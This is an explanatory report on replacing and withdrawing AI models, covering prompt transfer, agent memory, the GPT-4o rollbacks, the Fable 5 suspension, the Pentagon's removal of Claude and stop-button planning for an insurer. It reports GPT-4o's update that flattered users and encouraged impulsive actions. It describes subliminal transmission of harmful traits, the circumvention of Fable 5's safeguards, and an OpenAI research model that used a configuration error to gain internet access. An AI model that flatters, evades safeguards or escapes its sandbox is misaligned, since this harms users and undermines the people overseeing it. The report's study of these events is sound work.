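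Only 4.5% of the programmers' messages mentioned a set of tests. Without tests, a team may compare two models by their average scores, which can hide changes on individual questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as clearly better or worse only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. When they shuffled the models' labels at random, they found no such changes.

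| Upgrade | Test | Average score, in points | Clearly better | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The three models scored 62.8%, 64.6% and 60.7% on following instructions. A company with a pass mark of 60% would have approved all of them, although 40 of the 300 tasks went clearly wrong more often after the last upgrade. Nearly all of the drop in the average score came from formatting, since the average fell by only 0.04 points under more lenient marking that ignores small differences in layout. A person reading the answers might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact layout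 could stop working. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models pass only sometimes, so work that a model always gets right would probably change less.

Studies have found mixed results on how well prompts transfer between models. Kim cites *PromptBridge* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that accuracy drops substantially when people reuse a prompt on another model without adapting it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found a much smaller drop. Prompts tuned for one of its 11 models and used on another gave accuracy only 1.4% lower, on average, than the receiving model's ordinary prompt. However, this was a single test of reasoning about short texts, and it didn't require elaborate output. Both results could be right if, as *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* suggests, instructions about meaning transfer reliably but rules about output format need adapting.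 That would also fit the formatting problems Xu and Wu found.

Companies report that moving to a new model is manageable but has to be done repeatedly. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a business that has had to move all affected products to a new model roughly every 12 months. Its engineers can't judge a new model fairly with a prompt written for the old one, but if they also rewrite the prompt, they are testing two changes at once. At the software company Tursio, the first move took a couple of months, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). With a fixed procedure and a set of tests, a move now takes a couple of weeks.

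An agent's behavior can also change when its model is replaced. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents complied with their instructions after coming under pressure. Reloading an agent on the same model made no significant difference. Moving it to another model changed the rate by 3.3 percentage points for one pair of models and 2.5 for another, with no significant change for the third. These shifts are small, and all three models complied more than 93% of the time, but an agent that issues thousands of refunds could still make many more mistakes.

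### Memories that another model wrote

An agent's stored memory can lose much more. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave two small models, Llama and Qwen, 48 invented histories to summarise in notes. Each model then answered questions from its own notes and from the other model's.

| Model answering | Accuracy with its own notes | Accuracy with the other model's notes |
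|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |

Qwen wrote better notes than Llama, so both models did better with Qwen's notes. If a company upgraded from Llama to Qwen, Qwen would score 13 points lower with the old Llama notes than with its own. If the company then went back to Llama, the notes Qwen had written would help. For a company that went from Qwen to Llama and back, the rollback would hurt performance, because Qwen would have to use notes Llama had written. A team therefore has to test a rollback separately from the original switch.

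The effect almost disappeared when the models entered facts into a form with set fields for things like a project's deadline. Changing which model filled in the form then altered accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point. Goyal and Ray had designed the form around the facts in their invented histories, which is harder to do for real conversations.

They also tested memory that stores the original text and finds passages with an *index*, in which a separate program represents each passage as a list of numbers. Accuracy was 42.6% with the old version of that program and 54.5% after they switched the whole index to the new version. With only half of the index updated, accuracy rose to just 47.5%, less than half of the full improvement. Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so the half-updated index caused no error message.

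Rewriting the notes to repair them never brought the new model to 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes, because rewriting could not restore the missing facts. When the models could go back to the original history, Qwen reached 90% in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama never did because it hit its output limit every time. Keeping the original records made repair possible only for a model able to use them, and for real customers it also means storing private conversations for longer.

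### GPT-4o: a rollback and a removal

OpenAI reversed two decisions about GPT-4o within four months in 2025. In April it undid a faulty update, and in August it brought the model back after removing it.

The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April, made GPT-4o flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is an example of entanglement, and also of a feedback loop, because people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them.

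The test results before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

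The rollback worked well technically, but it could not help anyone who had already quit a job or sent an angry letter with the model's encouragement. OpenAI also could not learn from it how many people had done so. The company said it had not fully appreciated how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had become more common as "AI and society have co-evolved."

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some had become attached to the old model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours. It restored the model for paying subscribers. Some of them said they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and needed more time to move tasks such as generating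 creative ideas.

Both reversals took about a day because OpenAI still had what it needed to run the earlier model. In April, restoring that model solved most of the problem. In August, GPT-5 was running and there was no technical problem to solve, but some users did not accept it as a replacement. OpenAI could not have learned this by testing whether it could switch GPT-4o off and on.

OpenAI (2026) says the complaints directly shaped the replacement's next versions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and tone. On 13 February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The share must have been higher among the paying subscribers who could choose GPT-4o, and a count of users does not show how much the model mattered to them.

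The second removal was also incomplete. Other companies could still use GPT-4o in their own software, and OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations temporary access to some older models while they adapt their work. OpenAI's experience suggests that six months of overlap and changes to the successor can make a removal possible after an abrupt attempt has failed. It can't show which mattered more, or how the remaining users coped.

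### What successors inherit through training data

Removing a model doesn't necessarily remove its influence on later models, because developers often train new models on text that older ones generated. One danger is *model collapse*, in which models trained on each other's output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data.

For example, a rare expression might appear in only one of 100 documents. A model learns from them and writes 100 new documents, each with a 1% chance of containing the expression. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from the new documents, it cannot recover an expression that is missing from them. Even if the expression survives the first round, it can disappear in a later one, and the overall chance that it eventually disappears is 99%.

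The usual reply to this warning is that developers can keep the original data. If every new model also learns from the first 100 documents, the expression may become rarer, but it can't vanish from the training data. This works for text that already exists, including the original histories behind an agent's notes. To cover new events and expressions, developers also need a continuing supply of text written by people and a way to distinguish it from text written by models.

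Keeping the original data does not prevent a model from passing on unwanted traits. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, reported that a model can transmit a trait through data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers and discard any answer containing anything else.
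3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In the fuller account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), the student chose owls 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% afterwards. Numbers from a model that had not been told to love owls had no such effect.

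Dangerous traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects too. They then trained a student on the teacher's lists of numbers, after removing 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. Students that learned from the teacher's correct and apparently innocent solutions to school mathematics problems gave harmful answers, some recommending murder, about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the comparison models.

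Transmission depended on the teacher and student having the same or closely matched base models. For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect Qwen. Numbers from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other's models, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same starting point. Showing a model the numbers in a prompt, without training it on them, had no effect.

Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a teacher model and a student model start with identical weights, and one small training step changes the teacher's. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher on any material, its weights will almost always move partly in the same direction as the teacher's did. The proof covers only one small step, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect will be after a long training run.

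Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the models they studied, the strength of the effect depended on the size of this addition. A preference for cats passed on best with a small addition, and a preference for eagles with a larger one. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model chose wolves 50% of the time with the instructions used in its training but only 13% with no instructions, close to the 9% before training.

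This is a strong objection to treating subliminal learning as inevitable, but it may not apply to the clearest results of Cloud and colleagues. Those results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its service works. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues describe the traits they chose as simplistic and the mechanism as unclear.

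The experiments show that a retired model could pass traits to its successors, especially if they share a base model, but not that this has happened in a commercial product. If it did, deleting the old model would not remove the traits from its successors, and filtering its text for obvious signs of them might not keep them out. A company can prepare by recording which model wrote each part of its training data. If it later finds a fault in the old model, it will at least know which newer models to test and which earlier version it can restore without bringing the fault back.

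### Whether people can still do the work

A company that withdraws a model may expect its staff to do the work again, but their skills may have declined while they used the model. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured whether doctors' own skills decline when they use AI.

Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that points out possible growths. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those still done without it in the three months after.

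| Examinations without AI | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI was in routine use | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI was in routine use | 648 | 22.4% |

The 19 doctors were experienced. The fall of 6 percentage points is about a fifth of the original rate, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it, although the plausible range is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or the season may have made a difference. Adjusting statistically for some other factors left the association in place, but this can't account for differences nobody recorded.

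The study is an early warning, and a hospital would be wrong to assume that using AI usually leads to a 6-point drop. The benefit of the AI is uncertain too. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that randomised trials found the AI helped doctors detect more growths, but that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned this.

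If the decline is real, a hospital that fell back on unaided doctors would find about a fifth fewer patients with adenomas than its old records suggest. The Polish study can't show whether the doctors' detection would have recovered after a few weeks without AI, because they were still using it for other patients in the later period. A hospital can plan for a few difficult weeks more easily than for a permanent loss of skill.

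A hospital could find out by having doctors do a small, random share of examinations without AI each month. This would keep the figure current and give the doctors practice. But if the AI helps, the patients in that group would lose its benefit, so the hospital would need their consent and a good reason for the size of the group.

### Code that models have written

Programmers face a similar question about code they write with AI. In Kim's data, 43% of the changes carried a tag naming an AI coding assistant as a co-author. This figure can't be applied to software in general, because all the projects already used language models and their programmers were probably keener on AI than most. The tags also don't show how much of a change the assistant wrote, and programmers can use an assistant without leaving a tag.

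Finished code keeps running when the AI assistant that wrote it is turned off, but by Lehman's law of continuing change, somebody will eventually have to change it. If the company has lost access to only one model, another can probably read the code and take over. If it has lost access to all of them, its programmers will have to understand the code well enough to repair it themselves. Kim's count doesn't measure whether they do, or how long such repairs would take.

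Code written by a model may be harder to maintain because perhaps nobody ever knew why it works as it does. A programmer who writes code knows this at least for a while, but one who approves a model's code after a quick look may never know. The conversation with the assistant may contain the reasons, if somebody has saved it. But an assistant can also write explanations and tests that a hurried programmer would have skipped, and plenty of code written by people is hard to maintain too, such as the old COBOL systems in US government agencies.

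A company could use a few dozen routine repairs to test how well its programmers would manage without an AI assistant. Half the repairs would be in code written mostly by models and half in code written mostly by people, and programmers would do half of each group without the assistant. If the unaided repairs took much longer in both kinds of code, the programmers would be out of practice or just slower without help. If they took much longer only in the models' code, the code would be the problem, and the company could start by documenting the parts it would need to repair in an emergency.

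The company should also check whether its programmers' AI assistant and its product depend on the same AI provider. If they do, an outage at that provider would stop the product and leave the programmers without the assistant they use for repairs, much as Facebook's engineers lost their repair tools along with the network.

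## Withdrawing an AI model that is in use

In 2026 the US government twice ordered the withdrawal of models made by Anthropic. In February it gave its own military six months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, and the military took more than seven. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep a new model, Claude Fable 5, from foreign nationals, and within five hours Anthropic had begun cutting off all users. When each order came, the military had been building on Claude for about a year and was a day away from a war, whereas Fable 5 had been out for three days.

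### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received an export-control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a few organisations could use. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from having access to either, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

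The programmer Simon Willison used a script to record when the model stopped. It sent the word "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

| Eastern time, 12 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 |
| 9:57:59 p.m. | The script gets its last reply |
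| 9:59:00 p.m. | The script gets an error |

This customer lost access to the model 4 hours 38 minutes after the order, and the cutoff took about a minute. The error message read "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." Opus 4.8 is another Anthropic model, which the order did not cover. A person can follow that advice at once, but a program that requests Fable 5 by name will fail unless a programmer has already written code to try another model. Most customers had probably been using Opus 4.8 or something similar the week before, so going back should have been easy for them, though it would have been much harder a year later.

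Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company cut off Americans too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking customers' locations would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could switch off two models without affecting the others, but it couldn't separate users by nationality.

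The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same ones. It disagreed with the order but obeyed it that evening, and spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anyone who depends on a rented model should expect a withdrawal to come before the debate over whether it is justified.

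The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, 19 days after the cut-off, with the other companies' clouds to follow. The restored version has a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. A programmer who had tested Fable 5 on 11 June would therefore have needed to test it again in July.

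### When the Pentagon's removal of Claude began and ended

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, President Trump announced a six-month phase-out across the government on 27 February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then posted that he was labelling the company a supply chain risk, which would keep it out of military contracts. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's announcement.

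Later reports count the six months from different events. A Reuters story carried by Air Force Times says Hegseth made the designation on 3 March. Anthropic's court petition dates the formal notice to 4 March, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) also says Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, and adds that the Pentagon announced it on 5 March.

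| Starting event | Date | Six months later | Days from then to 5 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | 27 February | 27 August | 39 |
| Designation, according to Reuters | 3 March | 3 September | 32 |
| Formal notice | 4 March | 4 September | 31 |
| Pentagon's statement | 5 March | 5 September | 30 |

The removal was at least a month late, whichever of these dates is used. The end date comes from a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. On Monday 5 October, a department official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products." MeriTalk, which received the same confirmation, puts the designation eight months earlier, but just over seven months had passed since 27 February.

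It is less clear when the Pentagon's most important system, Maven Smart System, stopped using Claude. The military uses this Palantir platform to organise intelligence and identify possible targets. On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people told the BBC that Claude was still in use in the last week of September, including in operations against Iran, and described it as part of Maven. Both could be true if Palantir had moved Maven's main functions but not some smaller ones, or if the BBC's sources were partly describing earlier use. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the replacement models were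 still in testing on classified systems in June, so Maven's move can hardly have finished before the summer.

The removal may also be incomplete. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," and not for the uses Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted news story. This is narrower than the October statement. It may have been a loose answer to an unexpected question, but it does not rule out Claude being in use somewhere in the department.

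### Why the removal took seven months

Installing a different model was simple, a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but the work on everything connected to the model was slow. Maven contained prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that programmers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of Reuters's sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Each replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

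In March, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. If every use of Claude had needed that long, the removal would have continued into 2027. Changing the model inside an approved system may need less scrutiny than replacing the system, or the Pentagon may have hurried its approvals because of the deadline. The Pentagon has not said which, so another organisation cannot assume that it could finish in seven months.

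Meanwhile, an official told Reuters that staff were using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large sets of data by hand, work Claude had done before. Developers expected to lose the agents they had built to sift data. Kahn also worried that in the first weeks with a new model, people would still be checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Waiting can be sensible for one office, since the move may prove unnecessary. But if the move goes ahead, staff will also have to rebuild every workflow they created with the old model in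 the meantime.

The hope had some basis. As late as 3 September, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration did not entirely agree about Anthropic. Trump met Anthropic's chief executive twice in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had finished.

Anthropic's court cases could have slowed the removal of Claude only by encouraging people to wait, because neither ruling required the Pentagon to keep the model. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August a judge in California struck down one designation, along with wider restrictions on the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her ruling still left the military free to drop Claude. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington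 upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

The Pentagon confirmed the removal ten days after the second ruling, but this is weak evidence that the ruling ended the waiting, because Michael had said two weeks before the ruling that the work would be finished by the end of September. Nobody has published a breakdown of the delay. An organisation that wants one for its own withdrawal can record, for each use of the model, when a replacement was ready, when it was approved and when staff switched to it. The time until the replacement is ready measures technical work, the time from then until approval measures administrative work, and a long gap between approval and the switch suggests reluctance.

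On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its dispute with the Pentagon (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon may be able to bring Claude back, but it would have to rebuild and approve everything again.

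Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whoever made it. Lockheed Martin, which makes weapons for the Pentagon, expected the ban to have minimal effect because no part of its work depended on one supplier's model. The company made this prediction in the first week and had a reason to sound unworried. Still, a company that already runs two models has done much of the rebuilding and approval before it is ordered to stop using one.

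### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

In September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-using work on its most capable models after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause did not cover its less capable models. According to the reports, it halted internal work but did not interrupt the products customers use.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that training and internal use had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By that account, the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which fits only if OpenAI waited more than two weeks to react.

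Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier that year. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

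### Preparing to withdraw a model

Suppose an insurance company uses a rented model to decide 10,000 claims a day. The model reads each claim, approves or refuses it, pays approved claims and sends the customer a letter. The company should prepare for having to stop using the model.

A withdrawal plan begins by naming the people who may order a stop, with enough deputies that someone can be reached at any hour. Anthropic's order arrived on a Friday evening. These people need permission to act before anyone understands the fault, and they should know in advance which signs call for an immediate stop, such as payments to people who have made no claim. Their bonuses should not depend on the number of claims the model decides. The company also needs a list of outsiders who can force a stop, including regulators, governments and the model's supplier.

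Next, the company lists everything the model does. It can use the same methods as for any other component, including short deliberate interruptions to find undeclared uses. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic only after the ban, so they were making their lists while the deadline approached. The company then chooses a fallback for each use.

| Use | Fallback | What the company loses |
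|---|---|---|
| Urgent claims, such as a flooded home | Staff | Speed |
| Ordinary claims | They wait | Several days |
| Letters to customers | Standard letters | Explanations specific to the claim |
| Detecting fraud | A model from another supplier | Consistency, since it makes different mistakes |
| Summaries of phone calls | None | The summaries |

A fallback is useful only if it remains available when the original model is withdrawn. Opus 4.8 was a good substitute when Fable 5 became unavailable, because that order covered only two models. It would have been useless at the Pentagon, where the order covered everything Anthropic made. The company using the model therefore needs at least one fallback from another supplier for work that must continue. It should also ask that supplier for guaranteed capacity, since thousands of other customers may switch to it at the same time.

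The company then has to decide how selective the switch must be. It might want to stop payments but let the model keep drafting letters, or to stop decisions in only one country. The system can make these distinctions only if it has the necessary information when a request arrives. To separate users by nationality, Anthropic would have had to collect passports from all its customers beforehand, which would have been intrusive and, for most of them, unnecessary.

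The insurer should probably have separate switches for payments, decisions and letters, and one for each country where it is regulated. It should also keep a single switch that stops everything, because the narrower ones may fail or may not match the problem.

### How five days without a model becomes 24 days of delay

The company's staff can decide 2,500 claims a day without the model. If the model is off for five days, 50,000 claims arrive and the staff decide 12,500, which leaves a backlog of 37,500.

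Once the model is back in use, the company can decide 12,000 claims a day. Since 10,000 new claims still arrive each day, it can clear only 2,000 a day from the backlog. The 37,500 claims in the backlog therefore take almost 19 days to clear, so customers face delays for 24 days, including the five-day stop.

The general formula is:

days to clear = days off × (daily arrivals − fallback capacity) ÷ (capacity after the return − daily arrivals)

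| Days off | Backlog | Days to clear at 12,000 a day | Days to clear at 11,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 37,500 | 19 | 38 |
| 19, as with Fable 5 | 142,500 | 72 | 143 |

The company can shorten the recovery by deciding more claims while the model is withdrawn or after it returns. If it trained enough people to decide 5,000 claims a day, the backlog after five days would be 25,000, which would take 13 days to clear. If it kept its current staff but could decide 14,000 claims a day after the model returned, clearing the backlog would take 10 days. The second option may be cheaper, because the company can rent more of a model for two weeks, whereas it has to train people in advance and keep them in practice. But renting more of the model won't help if something else limits the daily total, such as a person having to check every large payment.

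The total number of claims waiting doesn't show how many are urgent. If 2,000 of the daily claims are urgent, the staff can decide all of them on the day they arrive and have time for 500 others. The remaining 7,500 customers a day have to wait, but none of them has an urgent claim, such as one for a flooded home. If 4,000 were urgent, urgent claims would pile up too, and the company would need another fallback for them.

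The calculation is optimistic in some respects. Customers who are waiting will phone to ask about their claims, which takes up staff time, and some will submit the same claim again. The figure of 2,500 may date from before the model arrived, and staff who have lost practice will be slower. The company can replace that figure with a measured one by having staff decide real claims without the model for a day, twice a year. This creates a small, planned backlog of 7,500 claims. The company can choose a quiet week for the test, which will also show whether the passwords, forms and standard letters still exist.

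### Stopping, and dealing with unfinished work

An agent may be partway through a task when the order to withdraw it arrives. If each claim takes the model 15 minutes and claims arrive evenly around the clock, about 104 are in progress at any moment. Some of those customers will have been approved but not yet paid, and others will have been paid but not yet sent a letter.

The company can let the model finish these claims if it is withdrawing the model for a commercial reason, or under an order that allows time. If it suspects that the model is making harmful decisions, it has to stop the claims halfway. A workable sequence is to block new claims, then cancel the passwords and keys that let the agent make payments, and then halt the agent. Cancelling the keys matters because the agent may have scheduled a payment for the next morning or started another program that keeps running after the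 agent is halted.

Staff then need to know the last step the agent completed on each unfinished claim. The agent should record every step in a log that staff can read when the model is off, not only in its own notes. Staff check the log against the bank's records before they act, because otherwise they may pay a customer twice. They can then finish the claim by hand, reverse what the agent did, or leave it until the model is back in use. At ten minutes each, 104 claims take about 17 hours, which the company should subtract from the staff hours available on the first day.

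If the model was faulty, the company also looks back at finished claims. A wrong refusal may have led a customer to borrow money or cancel a repair, and turning off the model doesn't undo that. The team has to choose a date from which it distrusts the model's decisions, count the decisions made since then and choose which to review. If the fault began three days before the model was turned off, reviewing all 30,000 claims from those days would take the whole staff 12 days, even if they did nothing else.

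To check that the stop worked, the company can copy Willison's script and send a harmless request every minute through every route to the model, including other companies' clouds. These requests won't detect employees who use the model through personal accounts. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could match four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents. When the difference is that large, people will be tempted to take work home, so the company needs to offer a tolerable substitute as well as block the model's address.

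### Deciding whether to bring the model back

Before stopping a model, the company should write down who may approve its return to use and what evidence they need. One person should be able to stop the model, but restarting it is less urgent and can require two people, at least one of whom doesn't run the claims department. During its September pause, OpenAI wanted to resume and also judged whether resuming was safe. Its tests were serious and found new flaws, but an outside check of the repairs would have been better evidence.

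The team should test a returning model as if it were new, because the supplier may have changed it, as Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards. The insurer could give the model a few hundred claims that staff decided during the stop and compare its decisions with theirs. It can then let the model decide 1,000 claims a day, then more, with staff checking a sample at each stage. This adds to the 19 days, because the model takes longer to reach 12,000 claims a day.

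Sometimes the model isn't coming back, or nobody knows whether it will. Some Pentagon officials and contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would allow a quick return. Saving the old prompts, settings and test results costs little and is worth doing, but delaying the replacement costs much more. A company can avoid the deliberate delays that Reuters described by setting a date, perhaps two weeks after the stop, to start moving to the replacement regardless of any rumours that the old model will return.

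### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. If a high-risk system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires its provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that normal use presents a serious risk.

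These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Claude, to restrict or withdraw it, and to fine a provider that refuses.

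The Act doesn't require an organisation to be able to keep working after it presses the stop button. It also excludes defence (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), so a European army in the Pentagon's position would have no duties under it.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary, so it has no date of application and organisations will not be fined for ignoring it. It recommends that organisations have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely, assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and plan for failures in high-risk systems that they get from other companies. An organisation that followed this advice would have most of the preparation described above.

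The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closest to requiring a fallback. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. If a firm relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function, Article 28 requires an exit plan that lets the firm stop using the service without disrupting its business or harming its customers. The firm must identify alternatives to the service, and it must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves.

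A rented model that decides an insurer's claims would very probably fall under these DORA rules, although they were not written specifically for AI. The AI Act's high-risk list includes pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention claims. The insurer in the example could therefore be legally required to plan its exit from the model but not to have a stop button for it.

The transition period would not have helped a European bank that used Fable 5 on 12 June. A government had forbidden Anthropic to continue the service, even if its contract required it to. An exit plan that depends on the supplier's cooperation needs a second version for when the supplier has to stop the same day.

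Legislators may add more duties. In October OpenAI told California's governor that it supported requiring "effective shutdown controls", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is only a proposal. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued in November that technical kill switches are redundant. Willison's log partly supports her in the case of rented models, since Anthropic already had a switch that worked within a minute. A law requiring only the switch would not have shortened the Pentagon's removal.

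## Whether society could become unable to switch off its AI systems

When Fable 5 stopped, its users could turn to another Anthropic model, and the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's competitors. A country that had to stop using AI altogether, perhaps because every model had the same dangerous fault, would have neither choice. Even if its government had the legal power to order a halt and working off switches, it might be unable to use them because hospitals, banks and shops had no other way to operate.

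### How the option could disappear

Suppose a country has 1,000 pharmacies. It could lose the option of switching off their AI in five steps.

1. *Each adoption is sensible by itself.* A pharmacy buys an AI system that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs. The system is faster than the staff and catches more mistakes, so other pharmacies buy it too.
2. *Adopters drop their fallback to save money.* At first each pharmacy keeps enough trained staff to check everything by hand. They cost £20,000 a year and the pharmacy hardly ever needs them, so it lets them go.
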